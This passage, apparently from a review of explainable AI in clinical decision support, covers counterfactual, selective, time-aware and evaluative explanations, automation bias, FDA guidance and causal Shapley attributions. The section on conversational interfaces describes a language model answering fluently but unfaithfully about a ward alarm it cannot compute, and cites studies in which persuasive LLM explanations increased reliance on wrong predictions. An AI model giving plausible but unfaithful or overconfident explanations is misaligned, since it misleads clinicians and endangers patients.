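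The written comments on counterfactuals were more negative, with 15 of 23 negative and 4 positive, whereas 15 of 24 comments on attributions were positive. But 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of these 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions. Participants may have disliked counterfactuals as the only explanation but still found them useful alongside another type.

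The study's design somewhat favored attributions. Their display contained the five features with the largest contributions plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it never covered fewer features than the other displays. The ranking task was also about which features mattered most, which is the information an attribution provides. Counterfactuals address a different question that was not part of the study.

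A change in ranking isn't necessarily an improvement, because there was no correct ranking to compare it with. Trust and understanding were self-reported. The model predicted high risk for every case, and every case also looked high-risk to a clinician, so the study can't show which explanation would help someone notice a false alarm. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one method of each type with its default settings. Four altered curves are harder to take in than "if lactate were 2.3", so a simpler counterfactual might have done better.

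Their recommendation to show attributions first and add other types of explanation is still reasonable for a ward alarm. The results support attributions for showing what the model relied on, but are much less informative about a clinician who already has a "what if" question.

### Interviews and heart recordings

The interviews by Röber and colleagues suggest the same. Clinicians preferred attributions because they could understand them at a glance, although two of the ten who discussed explanation types said they already knew attributions and might be biased. Some also found attributions too simple to believe. Counterfactuals took longer to understand but gave more insight, and one interviewee called them more "fluid" because they show the effect of a change. Another complained that a counterfactual draws attention from the real patient to a hypothetical one. Röber and colleagues conclude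 that attributions may suit quick decisions, while counterfactuals and rules are better for detailed analysis and audits.

The clinicians in the group convened by the UK regulator also complained about time. They found the original display of the counterfactuals overwhelming. A simplified chart was easier to interpret, but they thought it would still take considerable time to use in practice. They said the same of an attribution chart that the data scientists had considered simple, so the problem isn't confined to counterfactuals.

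In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) tried to generate realistic counterfactuals quickly. They used ten-second, 12-lead electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their neural network recognises normal recordings and four kinds of abnormality, including heart attacks and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle).

The researchers selected 27 typical recordings from real patients. To explain the network's classification of a new recording, the software picks the most similar typical recording from the other class and stretches or compresses it until the heartbeats line up. It then copies as few of its points into the new recording as it can while still changing the classification. Each explanation took less than a second on research computers.

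| Version | Points replaced | Network's answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole typical recording | 98% | 100% |
| Fewer points, heartbeats not lined up | 80% | 100% |
| Fewer points, heartbeats lined up | 78% | 81% |

Lining up the heartbeats makes the comparison easier to read but causes about one explanation in five to fail. Success also depended heavily on the target, with a rate of 99% when the software tried to turn a recording into one of a heart attack but only 13% for hypertrophy, for which it had 23 clear examples to learn from. The researchers call these explanations sparse, but the explanations are not minimal, because they change more than three quarters of a recording.

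A counterfactual can change the network's answer and still make no medical sense. Mozolewski and colleagues interviewed three practitioners with 3 to more than 40 years of experience reading electrocardiograms. The practitioners were concerned when the software turned a normal recording into one showing a heart attack by altering leads that did not match the known location of such damage. The explanation may be at fault, or it may correctly show that the network relies on the wrong leads. The practitioners also said some unexpected regions contained subtle signs they might have overlooked.

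All three practitioners preferred to see one counterfactual at a time, with the important regions highlighted. They wanted to choose the alternative diagnosis themselves instead of looking through every possible one, so the person asking would decide which y to use.

### How counterfactuals affect people's reasoning

Counterfactuals may also change what people believe and choose. Dai's (2025) doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, reports 13 experiments with 2,756 participants.

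In Dai's first six studies, people chose between competing explanations of the same facts. They preferred to attribute symptoms to a disease with a treatment than to one without, although a treatment doesn't make a disease more likely to be the cause. They preferred simple explanations even more strongly, though counterfactuals weakened that preference. If clinicians share the preference for things people can control, the oxygen counterfactual could be more tempting, because oxygen is the one feature in the ward model that a nurse can adjust by turning a dial. Dai did not test this.

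Two experiments with a mock decision-support app compared explanations of how things could have turned out differently in the past with explanations of how they could turn out differently in the future. People understood the app equally well with both and were equally satisfied with them. For the ward patient, however, "if she were to receive less oxygen" sounds more like a plan than "if she had needed less oxygen", and equal understanding doesn't show that people would act on the two sentences in the same way.

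The last five experiments were about risky decisions. People tend to choose a safe option when a problem is described in terms of gains and to gamble when the same problem is described in terms of losses. Participants were reluctant to switch to the less usual choice when an AI system proposed it, and more willing when a human expert did. They did switch when the AI's proposal came with a counterfactual explanation. The options in the standard version of this problem are equally good on average, so switching is evidence that counterfactuals persuade people, but not that they improve decisions. Counterfactuals could also persuade a clinician to abandon a correct first judgement.

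### The panel's two reasons

Kyrimi and colleagues reported that contrastive and counterfactual explanations were rated lower partly because they are not always feasible, especially when the model isn't causal. This objection is mostly mistaken for counterfactuals about the model, because finding them only requires running the model on altered inputs, whether or not it is causal. Contrasts can be even easier to produce. If a model adds up points for each diagnosis, as in the breathlessness example, we can subtract one diagnosis's column of points from another's.

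The reason is stronger when the counterfactual must also be realistic, as the results for hypertrophy show. It is also correct for questions about the patient's health, which a purely predictive model cannot answer. The panel's definition doesn't specify whether the "what if" question is about the model's output or the patient's health. Some panelists may have been thinking of the patient's health, and so gave a low rating to a much harder task than the one the software attempts.

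The other reason was that the importance of these explanations depends on the context, purpose and user. Studies with clinicians support this. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that found that confusing, mentally demanding or poorly matched explanations can leave clinicians' trust unchanged or reduce it.

In an emergency, a counterfactual usually takes too much attention, because the nurse has to look at the patient when the alarm sounds. She can use a list of three reasons to decide what to check, but to use the three counterfactuals she has to imagine three slightly less sick patients and remember that none of them is a recommendation. The software should show counterfactuals only when someone asks for them, such as a developer auditing the model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes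 "what if" images meant to help clinicians understand when a model fails, but does not yet test whether clinicians find them useful.

One "what if" question is worth asking even at the bedside. If the nurse sees that the patient has no oxygen mask, she may want to know whether the alarm would still sound with oxygen at 21%. The answer is a single number, 12%, so the alarm would not have sounded. Because she chose the change herself, the software doesn't need to search for one or define distance. When the panel asked for "what if" questions, it wanted answers on demand like this one.

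An explanation must contrast two diagnoses when a doctor has to choose between them. Heart failure and pneumonia, for example, need different treatments, so the doctor needs to know which finding distinguishes them. Separate justifications for each diagnosis, as in the list format that served radiologists poorly, don't identify that finding.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians reason contrastively but don't always welcome contrastive explanations from software. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts who wrote their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. One justified a diagnosis by citing the typical description of a seizure and the lack of signs of anything else. Yet the experts gave low scores to ready-made explanations that did the same. Perhaps those explanations excluded diagnoses that nobody was considering,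 or perhaps they were just badly written. If the first guess is right, the software needs a way to identify which alternative the doctor has in mind.

Contrastive explanations can also be short enough for an emergency. One of the practitioners who assessed the electrocardiogram explanations recommended giving emergency departments a concise reason why a recording departs from normal, which is contrastive because it answers "why abnormal and not normal?" For specialist clinics, the same practitioner recommended several counterfactuals to help tell subtypes of a disease apart.

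## Selected, time-aware, interactive and evaluative explanations

Four of the attributes the panel rated as desirable concern such differences between settings. An explanation can be selected (limited to a few causes), time-aware (suited to the time the user has), interactive (part of a conversation) or evaluative (giving evidence for and against each option). Kyrimi and colleagues think most of these attributes depend on the context and the user, so a designer needs to know which settings need them.

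### Picking a few causes from many

According to Miller, cognitive biases influence which one or two of an event's many causes people pick. Lai, Zhang and colleagues draw three common criteria from similar research in *Selective Explanations* (2023). People favour abnormal causes, so after a car accident they mention the unexpected lane change rather than the driver's speed of 75 miles an hour on a highway. They favour causes that someone could have controlled, such as the driver's drinking. They also favour relevant causes, such as those that were necessary for the accident to happen. Relevance depends partly on what the listener is comparing the event with.

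For the ward patient, each criterion can select a different feature. If most patients on her ward have chest infections, fast breathing and extra oxygen are normal there, so her lactate of 3 stands out. Oxygen is the feature a nurse can control most directly. If the nurse wonders why the alarm did not sound for a neighbour who has the same oxygen and lactate but breathes 16 times a minute, the answer is the breathing rate. The sizes of the attributions would not help to choose between the three features, because all are close to 1.0. Selecting by control is risky here because it draws the nurse's attention to the oxygen dial.

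### Teaching software to select

Explanation software usually shows only the features with the largest attributions. Lai and colleagues tried to imitate human selection more closely. In their method, people look at a few examples and mark the features they consider relevant to the task. A second, much simpler model learns from these marks to predict which features of a new case people would consider relevant, and the software plays down the others.

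The researchers tested the method on film reviews. A neural network judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that had contributed most. They had trained the network on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. In the selective version, the software turned a highlighted word grey if people were likely to call it irrelevant, as with "this" or "to". Participants then judged 20 reviews with the network's help. The researchers chose these reviews so that the network misjudged half of them.

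In an experiment with 161 people, a panel of earlier participants provided the marks. The table gives the results for people who saw randomly chosen reviews.

| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Judged the review correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Highlighted words that supported the right answer when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |

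(The first row follows from the overall rates of agreement with the AI, which were 69.0% and 63.3%.) Selection helped people reject wrong predictions without making them reject right ones. The last row suggests that this happened because people found many of the words that had misled the network irrelevant, so greying them out left a larger share of words that pointed to the right answer. The gain of 7 points would shrink to about 3 if the AI were right 85% of the time, because people would have fewer mistakes to catch.

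The benefit also depended on the cases. When participants saw a fixed set of 20 reviews, selection did not significantly change their accuracy in this experiment or in an earlier one with 118 people. Two of the 20 reviews accounted for a large share of the mistakes. I expect clinical cases to vary at least as much. Lai and colleagues think selection worked because their participants had reasonable intuitions about film reviews, and that it might not work if the people who supply the marks know little about the task.

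The earlier experiment showed how a filter can go wrong even when people understand the task. Participants supplied their own marks, some by listing the words they considered important. These lists contained only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones like "masterpiece". With so few examples, the second model often classified "best" and "like" as irrelevant. Other participants criticised the words the AI had highlighted, which produced 52 relevant words on average, including "annoying" and "worst". A hospital building such a filter would probably do better to have clinicians criticise real explanations than write lists.

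### What selection can hide

A larger ward model might learn to use the hour of each blood test, because doctors who order a test at 3 a.m. are usually worried about the patient. If the ward then started doing routine tests at that hour, the alarm would sound for patients who are well. Nurses would call the hour irrelevant to a patient's condition, so a filter trained on their marks would play down the one feature that shows the alarm is false.

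A filter for abnormality would do the opposite. Lai and colleagues recommend it for finding faults in a model because it puts surprising features first. They also turned irrelevant words grey instead of removing them, which made the display less clean but more faithful. They suggest that the grey words may have helped people notice errors by showing where the AI's reasons differed from their own.

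A nurse who phones the physician on duty about an alarm from a model with 55 features needs an explanation that selects only a few of them. Such selection is harmful when an investigator wants to know why the model missed a patient who later died, because the fault may lie in a feature that rarely matters.

### Ten seconds to read

A time-aware explanation has to leave time for checking as well as reading. An ordinary reader reads about four words a second, so a nurse with ten seconds could read a 40-word explanation and do nothing else. "Breathing 26, oxygen 40%, lactate 3" takes about two seconds, which leaves her eight to look at the patient, and she will see at once if there is no oxygen mask. With so little time, it also makes sense to put what she can check at a glance first, so oxygen comes before lactate.

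An explanation that is computed quickly can still take a long time to read. The electrocardiogram counterfactuals of Mozolewski and colleagues took less than a second to compute but altered most of the recording. Slow computation is easier to fix than slow reading. If SHAP takes eight seconds to explain a prediction, the hospital can run it before the alarm sounds.

When an explanation appears matters too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied software for trauma teams, who treat badly injured children while information about them is still coming in. Early advice rests on less information, but if the software waits for more, its advice may come after the team has acted. Shortening the advice can't remove this conflict.

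### What US guidance says about urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubts that clinicians can properly check a recommendation in an emergency. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

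Software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review, according to the guidance as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA bases its argument on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. FDA officials explained in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information.

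The guidance includes pairs of examples in which urgency determines whether the FDA intends to enforce its device requirements. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for the software on the left, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met.

| Requirements not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
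| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The ward alarm predicts events within 24 hours and belongs on the right. The guidance also lists sepsis and deterioration alarms among regulated devices. These alarms are still allowed, but their makers can't avoid regulation by adding a good explanation, however short.

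The 2022 version of the guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. The new version moves it to the fourth, so urgency now counts because it prevents review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes that the overall approach has not changed and that the FDA still hasn't made clear when a decision is time-critical. One of the FDA's own examples of software that supports time-critical decisions predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, but a doctor who receives such a prediction may well have an hour to think about it.

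The FDA's distinction is therefore coarser than the panel's attribute. To fit an explanation to the time available, a designer needs to know whether that is ten seconds, ten minutes or an hour, which the legal category doesn't specify. For exempt software, the guidance recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available, which would also be sensible for a regulated alarm.

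### Advice under time pressure

Experiments partly support the FDA's concern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but the researchers recorded a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as an expert abandoning a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

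A common way to measure reliance on advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew when time was short. They interpret this as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to information one has already seen. But they also note that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent. The larger errors are therefore better evidence of harm than the heavier reliance.

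Relying more on advice when rushed can even be sensible. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73% of questions about clinical scenarios correctly without a time limit and 50% with one. Language models scored 77% and 68% on the same questions under the same conditions, a drop that could be due to chance. The models' lead over the doctors grew from 4 points to 18. The doctors received no AI advice, but it would have been most useful to them under the time limit, when they were least able to check it.

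In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong advice from an AI, but they also rejected more of the right advice. The researchers did not assign the decision times, so this may partly be because harder cases took longer.

Whether people see an AI's advice before or after making their own decision seems to matter more when they are rushed. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with people who were not experts in the tasks. In two of them, people with less time tended to stay with whatever came first. In one, the AI's prediction came first, and they were less likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other, they made their own decision first and were less likely to give it up for the AI's advice. The third experiment found that under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster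 than those who saw it later, and about as accurate.

These experiments show that time pressure changes how people use advice, but they don't show how long an explanation should be, because none of them compared a short explanation with a long one. Still, nobody on a trauma team can use an explanation that takes two minutes to read. Time-awareness has little use at a weekly meeting where specialists spend twenty minutes on each patient, because almost any explanation will fit. It can do harm if the software treats every alarm as an emergency and withholds detail from a physician who has time to review the case.

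### From menus to conversations

The simplest interactive explanation is a menu of questions. Choosing a question runs a specific calculation or retrieves a stored fact, as in this menu for the ward alarm.

| Question | What the software does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the alarm sound? | compares her with the reference patient | breathing, oxygen and lactate each added about 1.0 to the log-odds |
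| What if she were on room air? | reruns the model with oxygen at 21% | the risk would be 12%, with no alarm |
| How old are the readings? | looks up when staff took them | oxygen: six hours |
| What does the model ignore? | shows a note by the developers | everything except these three measurements |

The answers are reliable because they come from the model and the patient's record, but somebody has to think of the questions in advance. Interaction can also happen without words. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a tool that retrieved images for radiologists, who could mark the useful ones to get more like them.

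A language model lets users ask anything in their own words, but its answers may not be faithful. Suppose the nurse asks, "Would the alarm still have sounded on room air?" A language model that can't run the ward model might reply that it would, because fast breathing and a raised lactate are both signs of serious illness. The reply makes medical sense but is wrong about the alarm, because developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not match the ward model's calculation.

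A safer design uses the language model only to work out which calculation the user wants. The software then runs it and displays the result. Mistakes are still possible, because a user who asks about taking the patient off oxygen may want to know the effect on the patient's health, not on the model's output. The display should therefore show which question the software answered, for example "risk score recalculated with oxygen at 21%; this does not predict the effect of removing oxygen".

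### Does interaction help?

Although the panel asked for more interaction, the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In an indirect test by Lai and colleagues, participants who supplied their own marks for the film reviews found the AI more useful than people who saw ordinary explanations did. This difference disappeared when the marks came from other people, even for the same 20 reviews. Having some control apparently made people like the AI more, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, and the extra work made the task more mentally demanding.

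*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves, though the studies it found had not tested this directly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) came closer to testing it by comparing an AI's predictions alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations, which appeared on screen word by word. People relied on the AI more with explanations, largely in cases where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made them much slower to respond, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

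Clinicians can also trust a model too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias when it was wrong. Similarly, physicians often accepted wrong answers from the dermatology assistant of Chanda and colleagues when a citation seemed to support them.

However, the studies of persuasive explanations and of the dermatology assistant's cited answers did not test the expected benefit of conversation, the chance to probe a doubtful answer. A physician who can ask "how old is that oxygen reading?" might catch an error that a persuasive paragraph would have hidden. A test would have to give some clinicians a fixed explanation and others the same explanation with the option of asking questions. It would also have to include wrong predictions and measure how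 well each group understood the model, how long they took and how often they followed bad advice.

Until someone does this, the best argument for interaction is that some questions are impossible to predict, so no fixed text could cover them all. For example, a patient deciding with her surgeon whether to have an operation may learn that a model estimates her risk of complications at 8%. She might want to know whether the model took account of an earlier operation or a medicine she has stopped taking, or whether its data included people of her age. In a trauma room, however, typing questions would take a clinician's hands and eyes off the patient.

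### Evidence for and against each option

Most decision-support systems recommend an option and then explain the recommendation. In 2023 Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe as helping users gather information and assess their own hypotheses. The hope is that users who keep control of the reasoning will rely less on the system when it is wrong.

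For the breathless patient with crackles in her lungs and no fever, a conventional system would give heart failure as the diagnosis, whereas an evaluative display would list the model's evidence for and against each possible diagnosis without recommending one.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | breathless (2), crackles (1) | none |
| Pneumonia | breathless (2), crackles (1) | no fever (−2) |
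| Asthma | breathless (2) | crackles (−1) |

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient took paracetamol this morning, which can bring down a fever, but this information isn't in the model's input. If she discounts the absence of fever, pneumonia rises to 3 points, the same as heart failure, so she should investigate both. She could have reached the same conclusion from a recommendation with a good contrastive explanation, but she would first have had to doubt the recommendation.

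People often fail to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. To establish its credibility, its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the proportion of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Errors this frequent right after a perfect start are unlikely in practice, but even the very experienced radiologists were strongly affected.

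Withholding the recommendation has had mixed results. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowd workers made decisions about nutrition. Workers who saw only an AI's explanations learned more than those who had no AI, but workers who also received a recommendation after making their own decision did not. In another study, some emergency and intensive-care physicians preferred a synthesis of the patient's information to a risk score that might challenge their authority, but that study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

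Mastrianni and colleagues measured the decisions that 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers from six health organisations made under time limits. Each participant went through 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. Participants had no AI support in some cases, saw a synthesis of the patient's information in others, and in others saw the synthesis followed by a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong.

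Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the synthesis and recommendation than with no support. The synthesis alone did not lead to a significant improvement, but the two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other either, so the results do not show that the recommendation made the difference. With 35 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of the synthesis. Neither kind of support slowed people down.

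This was also not quite a test of Miller's proposal, because a synthesis of the patient's information is not a list of evidence for and against each option. The recommendation also came at the end of the case, after many participants had made a provisional decision. Some used it to check their reasoning, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. The results are compatible with a compromise in which clinicians weigh the evidence themselves before seeing the system's recommendation.

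### Models that inform and models that judge

A panel member distinguished models that inform clinicians from models that make judgements, and US guidance makes a similar distinction. Under that guidance, a list of treatment options can count as support for a professional's judgement, but a specific directive normally can't.

The ward alarm shows that a model can do both. The figure of 26% is information, but somebody decided that the alarm should sound at 20%. If a missed deterioration costs M and a false alarm costs F, sounding the alarm is worthwhile when

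risk × M > (1 − risk) × F

At a risk of 20%, the two sides are equal if M is four times F, so the threshold implies that missing a deteriorating patient is four times as bad as disturbing a nurse for nothing. A nurse already caring for two critically ill patients may reasonably disagree, since a false alarm does more harm that night. An explanation of the 26% alone doesn't reveal this trade-off. To be evaluative, it would have to state the threshold and the relative harms it assumes.

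Evaluative explanations are essential when the choice between several reasonable options depends on values. For example, one cancer treatment may offer a better chance of survival and another fewer side effects, and a bare recommendation would hide that the patient has a choice to make. But when a patient's heart has stopped, the team already knows what to do, and a table of pros and cons would only delay them.

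### Designing for a particular setting

The 66% for "evaluative" may reflect which settings the panelists had in mind as much as what they thought of the attribute. A panelist who thinks evaluative explanations are essential for choosing a cancer treatment but harmful during a cardiac arrest might give them a 4 out of 7, while one who is thinking only of cancer might give them a 7. Kyrimi and colleagues plan to study acute medicine and chronic conditions separately, along with different purposes, which should help distinguish the effect of setting from opinions of the attribute.

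In the meantime, a designer shouldn't drop these attributes just because they fell short of 80%. Calling them context-dependent means that somebody has to examine the context. For the ward alarm, the designer could time how long nurses look at the screen before they act, and write down what they ask each other when the alarm sounds. If they keep asking whether a reading is up to date, the explanation should show the reading's age by default. If their questions vary from patient to patient, the nurses need a way to ask the software or a colleague. The designer should also check which features would have exposed past false alarms, and make sure the short version of the explanation includes them.

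## What makes an explanation causal

Many of the questions nurses ask about an alarm will be about causes, and the same question can have different meanings. "Why is her risk so high?" may mean "Which measurements led the software to 26%?", "What is making her so ill?" or "What can we do about it?" The panel's definition of "causal", to "provide relevant causal information", covers all three without distinguishing them.

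| Subject | Answer for the ward patient | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the output | a respiratory rate of 26, oxygen at 40% and a lactate of 3 | change the inputs and rerun the model |
| Causes of the outcome | perhaps pneumonia | examine her, using what medicine knows about the disease |
| Effects of treatment | perhaps antibiotics would lower her risk and less oxygen would raise it | run a trial, or carefully compare similar patients |

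The causes of an outcome and the effects of treatment are easy to confuse, but we can know one without knowing the other. Old age may be one reason a patient is likely to die, but doctors can't treat it. Extra oxygen may keep a patient with pneumonia alive, even though a lack of oxygen in the air didn't make her ill.

As with "what if" questions, we don't know which subject the panelists had in mind, but the developers who told Kyrimi and colleagues that causal explanations are hard to produce were probably thinking of the patient.

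### Oxygen and death in 2,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half with a mild illness and half with a severe one. The figures are invented.

| | Little oxygen | Much oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 800 patients, 16 died (2%) | 200 patients, 2 died (1%) |
| Severe illness | 200 patients, 60 died (30%) | 800 patients, 160 died (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 patients, 76 died (7.6%) | 1,000 patients, 162 died (16.2%) |

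Patients who received a lot of oxygen died more than twice as often as those who received little. But when mildly and severely ill patients are considered separately, those who received a lot of oxygen died less often in both groups. The totals are misleading because doctors gave a lot of oxygen mainly to severely ill patients, who were more likely to die anyway.

If severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, we can calculate how many would die if everyone received the same treatment. With much oxygen, 1% of the 1,000 mild patients and 20% of the 1,000 severe patients would die, which is 210 deaths or 10.5%. With little oxygen, 2% and 30% would die, which is 320 deaths or 16%. Giving everyone much oxygen instead of little would therefore save 110 lives.

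Suppose a model's only input is the amount of oxygen a patient is given. It correctly predicts a 16.2% risk of death for patients on a lot of oxygen, and the average risk is 11.9%, so oxygen gets an attribution of +4.3 percentage points. This attribution is faithful to the model. But a clinician who mistook it for oxygen's effect on risk would turn the oxygen down, and more patients would die.

Richens, Lee and Johri (2019), in *Counterfactual diagnosis*, describe a finding that hospitals treated pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma, so fewer of them died. A model trained on such records will treat asthma as protective. An attribution would faithfully show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and someone might conclude that these patients need less care.

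### Causal graphs and "do"

A causal graph shows which variables influence which. The one for the oxygen example has three arrows:

- severity → oxygen, because doctors give more oxygen to sicker patients
- severity → death, because sicker patients are more likely to die
- oxygen → death, because oxygen affects survival

Severity is a confounder, meaning it influences both the treatment (oxygen) and the outcome (death). Oxygen and death are therefore associated in two ways, through the effect of oxygen and through severity. A simple comparison of death rates mixes the two.

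The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a treatment from intervening to give it. P(death | oxygen = much) is the proportion of deaths among patients who received much oxygen. P(death | do(oxygen = much)) is the proportion of patients who would die if clinicians gave all of them much oxygen. In the causal graph, "do" removes the arrow from severity to oxygen, because severity no longer affects who gets the treatment. A randomised trial removes the same arrow in practice by assigning treatment at random.

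The adjustment formula calculates the result of "do" from ordinary records:

P(death | do(oxygen = much)) = Σ P(death | oxygen = much, severity) × P(severity)

Half of all patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, so the sum is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 10.5%. The ordinary proportion uses only the patients who actually received much oxygen, of whom 20% were mildly ill and 80% severely ill, which gives 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 16.2%.

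*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) measures confounding as the difference between a treatment's association with an outcome and its effect on that outcome. In the records, patients given a lot of oxygen have mortality 8.6 points higher, but the oxygen reduces mortality by 5.5 points, so the bias is 14.1 points. When there are several confounders, the method uses Shapley values to divide the bias among them. It can only do this for characteristics the hospital has recorded.

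They list three conditions for calculating a causal effect from records. There must be no unmeasured confounders. Each type of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. If every severe patient had received much oxygen, we would have no figure for severe patients who received little. Lastly, the treatment in the records must be the one we want to know about. If "much oxygen" sometimes meant a face mask and sometimes a ventilator, we could not tell from the 10.5% what to expect from face masks.

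The formula also needs the right graph. Suppose staff recorded severity a day after treatment began, and too much oxygen had itself made some patients severely ill. The arrow would then run from oxygen to severity, and adjusting for severity would hide the harm oxygen had done. If nothing else influenced who received oxygen, the simple comparison of 16.2% with 7.6% would be correct. The 2,000 records are the same in both cases, so no one can tell whether oxygen saves lives or causes deaths without knowing when and why staff recorded the numbers.

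### Reading attributions as causes

A better model would receive both oxygen and severity. Suppose it predicts each patient's risk of death as the death rate in the matching cell of the table, so a severely ill patient receiving a lot of oxygen gets 20%, which is 8.1 percentage points above the average. SHAP divides these 8.1 points between the two features. The split depends on how the software fills in severity when it has only the oxygen level.

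Marginal SHAP draws severity values from all patients, half of whom are severely ill. Conditional SHAP draws them only from patients receiving a lot of oxygen, 80% of whom are severely ill. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which oxygen and severity are not. The other two methods in the table use the causal graph.

| Method | Risk from oxygen alone | Risk from severity alone | Attribution for oxygen | Attribution for severity |
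|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 10.5% | 25% | −3.2 | +11.3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 16.2% | 22% | +1.15 | +6.95 |
| Causal Shapley values | 10.5% | 22% | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | not needed | 22% | −2.0 | +10.1 |

Conditional SHAP gives oxygen a positive attribution because it is a sign of severe illness, even though changing oxygen from little to much always lowers the model's prediction. Marginal SHAP, often called "interventional", gives oxygen a negative attribution, which looks more like a treatment effect. But the intervention changes only the number given to the model. The attribution matches the effect on the patient here only in direction, and only because the invented model includes the one confounder. Günther and colleagues say it is a common mistake to think that interventional SHAP reveals real-world causal relationships.

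A clinician would want to know the effect of oxygen on a patient's risk, but no row gives that number. Giving a severely ill patient a lot of oxygen instead of a little lowers her risk by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%. The attributions are smaller because they compare her with an average over all patients and split the credit between two features. To find the effect of oxygen, we have to compare the two treatments for the same kind of patient.

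Attributions can mislead readers even about what causes the model's output. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor with a 43-year-old patient and a chart in which the SHAP value for age rises from −0.22 at 43 to zero at 53. The doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. But in one of their examples, the SHAP values rise with age while the predicted risk falls when they increase only the patient's age. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which the chart for age doesn't show. The doctor's conclusion is safe only if the model is additive, as the ward formula is on the log-odds scale.

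### Shapley values that use a causal graph

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to build causal knowledge into attributions. Causal Shapley values need a complete causal graph of the features. In their calculation, fixing a patient's severity limits oxygen to the values it would normally take at that severity, but fixing her oxygen leaves severity varying as it does across all patients, because oxygen doesn't influence severity. Asymmetric Shapley values can work with partial causal knowledge. They can use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so severity gets its credit first and oxygen gets what remains. Shapley Flow assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of the variables, which separates severity's direct contribution from its contribution through oxygen.

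Hospitals rarely have a complete causal graph, so Ng and colleagues estimate one from the data. Their method, Causal SHAP, takes a trained model, a patient's record and the dataset as inputs, and has three steps.

1. An algorithm called PC starts with a line between every two variables. It removes a line if the two variables are unrelated once certain others are known, and turns the remaining lines into arrows where the pattern of relationships permits.
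2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. To find a feature's total effect on the outcome, the software multiplies the strengths along each path from the feature to the outcome and adds up the paths.
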